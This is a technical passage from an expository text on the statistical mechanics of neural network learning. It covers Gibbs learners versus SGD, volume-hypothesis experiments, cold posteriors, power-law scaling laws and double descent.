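For very wide networks, even the total volume can be the wrong quantity to measure. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, study networks whose output is an average over n neurons in the last hidden layer. With this scaling, the hidden neurons still adapt to the data when n is infinite, unlike those in the neural tangent kernel limit. The networks have fixed depth, and their inputs are uniformly random strings of d bits.

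They define the reduced entropy of a target as

−(1/n) × ln(prior probability that a random network has mean squared error of at most ε)

in the limit of large n. This has the opposite sign to the physicists' entropy s(ε), so a low value means that a relatively large share of the prior is close to the target. The prior probability itself shrinks exponentially as the network widens. Their Gibbs learner also uses a γ proportional to n. A bound that charges for γ or for the whole volume therefore becomes useless as n grows, even if the cost per neuron is small.

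Vaintrob and Hänni proved that this penalty per neuron determines what the learner can learn from a number of examples that grows only as a power of d.

If the reduced entropy is at most a power of d, a Gibbs learner at a suitable temperature reaches a low test error from a reasonable number of examples. The main step in the proof compresses the infinitely wide network to one of moderate width that gives almost the same output on every input. The compression keeps a sample of the neurons, preserves the few directions in which the data have changed them substantially, and replaces the other directions with fresh random noise. Networks of moderate width are few enough that a union bound ensures low test error when training error is low.

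The converse holds if the temperature is also not too low, with γ/n at most a power of d. A network of moderate width can memorise the m training examples, and copying each of its neurons many times gives a wide network that does the same. The prior therefore puts reasonable weight, per neuron, on networks that fit the data, which limits how far the Gibbs distribution can be from the prior. So if the Gibbs learner usually draws accurate networks, they can't be too rare under the prior. The limit on the distance between the two distributions grows with γ/n, so the argument doesn't cover arbitrarily low temperatures.

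Each property also holds exactly when some network of moderate width, with weights of moderate size, computes the target accurately. Kernel methods need far more data for some targets that meet this condition, such as parity rules.

The theorem is much coarser than a learning curve, because requirements of d² and d²⁰ examples both count as reasonable. The exponents in the proof also grow with depth. The theorem concerns the number of examples rather than computing time, and Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that any practical training method finds the Gibbs distribution.

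## Do trained neural networks follow these learning curves?

The learners in these theories draw a network from a distribution or average over the whole distribution. Engineers instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Whether SGD picks solutions as a Gibbs learner would is a separate question from whether measured learning curves have the predicted shapes. For example, students trained with Adam, a variant of SGD, followed the exponents that Nguyen and Barbier calculated for a Bayes learner, but that doesn't show that Adam samples from the posterior.

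### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared training with Bayesian sampling directly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They repeated the training a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from new random weights each time and stopping when the training error reached zero. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images, then drew a million labellings from an approximate posterior.

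There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images. More than half of these labellings have between 47 and 53 errors, and fewer than one in 10^24 has three or fewer. Yet the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the SGD runs and 90% of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior draws. Both methods found 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws.

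Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main reason these networks generalise, because the prior already favours accurate labellings before any training. This is a reasonable conclusion for this task, but the agreement is less striking than it seems from the number 10^30. They also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, and that some images were much harder than others. Two learners that tend to misclassify the same few digits will produce mostly the same labellings, even if they choose their weights differently.

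Mingard and colleagues also approximated the trained network's posterior with a Gaussian process, which matches a network only when its layers are infinitely wide. The neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in very wide networks, was a worse model of SGD and missed labellings that made up about a third of the SGD runs.

Variants of SGD sometimes have lower error than the posterior. On a radar dataset with 301 training examples, Adam had an error of 4.6%, compared with 5.4% for the Gaussian process.

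### Drawing networks until one fits

A more direct test is to build a Gibbs learner. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew every weight at random, checked whether the network classified all the training examples correctly, and repeated until a network did. This "guess-and-check" procedure is a Gibbs learner at zero temperature, and it is extremely slow. A network whose outputs were fair coin flips would fit 16 yes/no labels about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 labels about once in 4 billion.

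The training sets therefore had only 2 to 32 images, from two classes. The network was a version of LeNet, an early image-recognition design, with more than 10,000 parameters. Some settings of those parameters fit every training image and mislabel all 10,000 test images, but guess-and-check did not find them. The test accuracy of guess-and-check was similar to that of SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the networks that fit the data, the ones that generalise well take up more of the weight space.

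That comparison matched networks with similar training loss. In a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues said that SGD "would perform much much better" without the matching, because guess-and-check mostly finds networks with higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that the matching hides a large difference in test accuracy between SGD and guess-and-check. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that fit the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD's average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

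The scale of the weights matters because large weights make a network very confident. Once it classifies every training image correctly, its loss is close to zero, the gradients nearly vanish, and SGD stops improving the network. Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant doesn't change these networks' answers.

In this experiment, SGD's error was under 4%, compared with about 17% for the Gibbs learner. Peleg and Hein found that SGD's networks had decision boundaries further from the data. Wide margins also help in the theory of the continuous perceptron, but there the widest margin lowers the Gibbs learner's error by only about a fifth. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks that guess-and-check had found. Although these networks already fit the data perfectly, further training improved nearly all of them.

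Making the networks wider helped SGD but left guess-and-check about the same. Making them deeper hurt guess-and-check and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least when there are very few examples.

The architecture still contributes to generalization, since 83% accuracy from 16 images is far better than chance. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) reproduced Chiang and colleagues' result with a different loss function, but could not reproduce it with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions.

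### Why a random network can generalise at all

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that guess-and-check generalises if a much narrower network could have produced the labels. Let p be the probability that a network with random weights computes exactly the same function as this narrow teacher. Then with probability at least 1−δ, the chosen network's error is below ε once

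m ≥ [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/ε

The proof resembles the one for the cardinality bound. Guess-and-check would find the teacher's function after about 1/p tries, so it effectively chooses from a list of about 1/p functions fixed before the data are used.

The probability p can be surprisingly large because wide networks have many unused parts. Suppose a student has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output, for a total of 102,001 parameters. Each parameter takes one of 16 values, including zero. The teacher has only 10 hidden neurons.

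1. The student can copy the teacher with 10 of its own neurons. This fixes 1,010 parameters.
2. It then needs the right output weights: 10 copied from the teacher, 990 equal to zero, and one bias. This fixes another 1,001.
3. The incoming weights and biases of the other 990 neurons can have any values, because nothing they compute reaches the output. This leaves 99,990 parameters free.

So p is at least 16^(−2,011), and about 56,000 examples guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence. The cardinality bound, which counts all 102,001 parameters, gives about 2.8 million examples for the same guarantee.

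This argument needs discrete weights, since an exact copy has zero volume when the weights are continuous. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, showed that if the copy still works after small changes to every weight, the approximate copies fill enough volume for the argument to hold. If a network of width w and depth d can reproduce the target, a random network of width W and depth D that fits m examples has an error of at most about wdWD/m, up to logarithmic factors.

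The analysis also allows for wrong labels, which the random network has to fit along with the right ones. If a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong, the bound for very deep networks of width W is about Wρ. This guarantee is weak because, at a width of 1,000, it becomes useless once more than one label in a thousand is wrong.

These theorems show that a Gibbs learner can do well, but they don't show that it does as well as gradient descent. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that it does worse in one case, matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of several matrices. The Gibbs learner generalises worse as the matrices get wider, while gradient descent still generalises. More depth helps the Gibbs learner here, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in image classifiers.

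### Does the gap close with more data?

Mingard and colleagues found close agreement with 10,000 examples, and Peleg and Hein found a large gap with 16. Training set size might explain the difference. To test this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko needed a way to sample networks that guess-and-check would never find.

The study used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a physics method for counting states too rare to find by random sampling. The algorithm takes a random walk through the possible weights and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It avoids combinations it has already found to be common, so it also spends time on rare ones. The networks had to sort images into ten classes. Each weight was +1 or −1, and the number of weights ranged from about 76,000 in the smallest network to about 152,000 in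 the widest. The longest run, for the widest network, took 645 hours.

The table compares two errors for the smallest network: the most common test error among weight settings that fit all the training images, and the average error after gradient descent. The ratios are between these two errors.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Ratio | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent | Ratio |
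|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71.5% | 41.3% | 1.7 | 68.3% | 41.2% | 1.7 |
| 300 | 33.4% | 16.8% | 2.0 | 37.9% | 23.5% | 1.6 |
| 600 | 25.0% | 11.5% | 2.2 | 32.7% | 23.6% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the difference in percentage points generally shrinks as the training set grows, and they think this resolves the conflict. But both errors are falling, so the difference would shrink even if gradient descent kept the same relative advantage. That advantage shrinks on the clothing images but grows on the digits, and the same happens with the deeper and wider networks they tried. So it is unclear whether the two methods would agree with 10,000 examples.

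*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that the Gibbs learner can even outperform SGD. It uses methods from molecular simulation to map how many networks have each level of training loss and test performance. The version published in 2026 reports that the most common networks at low training loss generally perform better on test data than those SGD finds, especially when the networks are narrow. This is hard to reconcile with Peleg and Hein's results unless the dataset, the width or the tuning of SGD makes a large difference, and all three probably do.

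### At what temperature?

SGD resembles a Gibbs learner at a temperature above zero, because each small batch gives a slightly wrong gradient, and this noise perturbs the weights much as thermal noise would. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from a Gibbs distribution with a temperature proportional to the gradient noise if that noise were equally strong in every direction and constant throughout training. In real networks the noise differs between directions and changes as the weights move, so the temperature is at best approximate.

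Training may also be too short to reach equilibrium. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare this to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast to crystallise. They argue that gradient-based training cools the network too quickly and traps it in a solution that doesn't generalise. Their optimiser, based on the Wang–Landau method, explores more widely and removed the delay.

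Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks, have a temperature that researchers can set exactly, at least in principle. In this field, T = 1 means the ordinary posterior, and a "cold" posterior raises the posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/T with T below 1. T = 1 should predict best if the prior and the noise model are right, but researchers have often found that colder posteriors do better. In *Priors Matter* (2025), a study of Bayesian agents learning simple video games by trial and error, lower temperatures also went with higher scores.

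One explanation is that the labels are cleaner than the model assumes. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if five people independently give it the same label. If each person would choose that label with probability q, all five do so with probability q^5. The posterior should then count the label five times, which it does at T = 1/5. Other possible causes are the prior and data augmentation, which adds shifted or flipped copies of each image.

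The cold posterior effect may also arise because the methods in use don't really sample the posterior. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested several fast approximations with four families of priors, on three image datasets without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The choice of approximation mattered a lot and the choice of prior hardly at all. The effect was pronounced for methods that treat the weights as independent of each other. Earlier work had shown that this can make predictions too uncertain, and cooling compensates for that.

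The experiment can't show how the exact posterior would behave, and it tested only simple priors. But it suggests that many reported cold-posterior effects come from the approximations rather than from Bayesian learning itself.

### Power laws in real data

The early evidence on the shape of learning curves came from small artificial tasks, where Cohn and Tesauro found both exponential and 1/m curves. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Over a wide range of sample sizes, the error fell as a power of m, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data with an exponent of 0.35, and about 20,000 times as much with 0.07.

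These exponents are smaller than the values of 1/2 or more that the theory gives for a fixed number of parameters. They fit better with the theory of targets that always have finer detail to learn. For a Gaussian process with noisy data, for example, an exponent of 0.28 would mean that the variance of the i-th component falls as i^(−1.39). Until someone measures the variances independently, this is only a description.

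Language models also have a second limit, because a model with too few parameters can't use all its data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the log-loss per token (a word or part of a word) with

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/m^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and m is the number of training tokens. The formula gives these losses:

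| Training tokens | 1 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.70 | 2.42 |
| 100 billion | 2.39 | 2.12 |
| 1 trillion | 2.22 | 1.95 |
| 10 trillion | 2.14 | 1.87 |

The smaller model cannot get below 2.04, however much text it is trained on. Training requires computing roughly proportional to N times m, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. The classical curves leave out this choice because they plot error against data alone and put no limit on how long the learner can search.

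The exponent is also not known accurately to two decimal places. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted data from the same experiments, and the exponent for data rose from 0.28 to 0.37 while the floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82. The two are hard to estimate separately because a higher floor leaves a smaller excess, which then has to fall faster.

### Deriving the exponent from text

Some theories derive the exponent from the statistics of the data instead of fitting it. The simplest relies on some facts being much rarer than others. Suppose the ith most common fact in a body of text appears with frequency proportional to i^(−(1+a)), and a learner gets a fact right once it has seen it.

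1. After m examples, the learner has probably seen the facts whose frequency is above 1/m. There are about m^(1/(1+a)) of them.
2. The total frequency of all the rarer facts is then about m^(−a/(1+a)), and so is the error.

With a = 0.5, for instance, the error falls as m^(−1/3). Word frequencies follow a power law of this kind, but they don't directly measure how important each feature is, as Nguyen and Barbier note about their own similar assumption.

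In 2026 Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues proposed a theory based on two measurable quantities. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens falls as the distance n between them grows, say as n^(−b). The second is how quickly the next token's uncertainty falls toward its limit as a predictor sees more of the preceding text. Suppose that with n preceding tokens, the excess over that limit falls as n^(−c).

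With m tokens, sampling noise in an estimated correlation is about 1/√m, so the learner can detect correlations only up to a distance of about m^(1/(2b)). If it fully uses the text within that distance, its excess loss is about m^(−c/(2b)). With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the exponent would be 0.25. The prediction has no adjustable constants and matched the curves of small language models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

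The reasoning resembles Nguyen and Barbier's. In both cases more data lets the learner detect weaker signals, and the exponent depends on how much error the undetected signals leave. The models in these tests are far smaller than the largest language models, but the theory predicts the exponent from the text alone, which makes it much easier to refute than a theory that fits the exponent to measured learning curves.

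### Curves that get worse

In LCDB 1.1, the database of measured learning curves, some learning methods produced irregular curves far more often than others, and rescaling the inputs rarely helped. On some of the curves, error rose with more data. This cannot happen on average to a Bayes learner with the right prior, because it already has the lowest average error available, and if an extra example raised that error, the learner could do better by ignoring the example.

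Ordinary regression shows how another learner can get worse. Suppose the labels are a linear function of 100 independent, normally distributed inputs, plus noise with a quarter of the signal's variance. One learner minimises its squared training error and, if several sets of weights tie, picks the smallest. The Bayes learner knows the sizes of the signal and the noise. Their errors, as multiples of the signal's variance, are:

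| Examples | Least squares | Bayes learner |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 2.6 | 0.43 |
| 110 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

With about 100 examples for 100 weights, there is barely one way to fit all the labels. Fitting their noise then takes very large weights, which make the learner's predictions much worse. Error is lower with far fewer examples, because there are many ways to fit them and the learner can choose one with smaller weights, and with far more examples, because the learner can't fit the noise. A penalty on large weights, set to match the noise, turns this learner into the Bayes learner and removes the peak in error.

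Much of the simplest theory assumes that the learner is optimal, and an irregular learning curve rules that out. But the statistical mechanics of learning can also handle learners with the wrong prior or temperature, so an irregular curve doesn't contradict it.

### Load, temperature and random labels

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit completely random labels. Common safeguards, such as penalties on large weights, did little to prevent this. They argued that the result made it hard to explain generalisation by limits on what a network can fit. Martin and Mahoney replied that physicists had seen such behaviour decades earlier and that two quantities could explain it.

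The "very simple deep learning" model has two parameters, the load (the amount of data relative to the size of the model) and the temperature. Adding noise to the data lowers the effective load, and stopping training early raises the temperature. A network may generalise well at one combination of the two and badly at another, with a sharp boundary in between. If noisier data push it over the boundary, changing the number of training steps may bring it back.

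Load, the number of examples per weight, explains why a network that can fit random labels can also learn real ones. A perceptron with continuous weights can fit almost any set of random labels as long as there are fewer than two examples per weight. With one example per weight, it can therefore memorise noise, yet a Gibbs learner trained on a teacher's labels already has an error of 34%, compared with 50% for guessing. With ten examples per weight, it can no longer memorise random labels, and its error on the teacher's rule is about 6%. Modern networks often have so many weights that they can still memorise random labels.

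Martin and Mahoney describe the rest of the argument as qualitative and warn against applying it too broadly to real networks. They don't calculate where the boundary lies for any of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained.

Treating noise as a lower load doesn't always work. For the perceptron with ±1 weights, flipped labels only delay the sudden drop in the error bound, much as a lower load would. But enough noise in the inputs removes the drop, which no change in load can do.

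Temperature is an even rougher analogy. A Gibbs learner at a high temperature has reached equilibrium and no longer depends on where it started, while the weights of a network that stops training early still depend on their starting values. Martin and Mahoney also describe the batch size and the scale of the starting weights as temperature-like quantities. These may all limit how closely a network fits its data, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on which network training produces.

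### Data that break the assumptions

Every precise curve in the theory requires a known data distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs or English sentences. In practice, people measure the error at several small sample sizes and extrapolate. This works well when the error follows a smooth power law. It would fail badly for a learner like the perceptron with ±1 weights, whose error drops suddenly to zero with little sign of the drop at smaller sample sizes.

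The theory also assumes that examples are independent, but sentences from one article share a topic and an author, and collections of web pages contain many near-copies. A million such examples may carry much less information than a million independent ones, so the number of examples on the horizontal axis isn't equivalent to m in the formulas.

Deliberate repetition is easier to analyse. If a Gibbs learner is trained on every example r times, each mistake counts r times, and a hypothesis with k mistakes on the original data has its weight multiplied by e^(−rk/T). This is equivalent to training on each example once at temperature T/r, so repetition lowers the effective temperature without adding information.

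In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training language models on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on the same amount of fresh text, and that further repeats helped less and less. A learner at equilibrium would have used everything in the text the first time. The benefit of repeating therefore suggests that a single pass leaves a network well short of equilibrium. The largest language models have often trained on most of their text only once.
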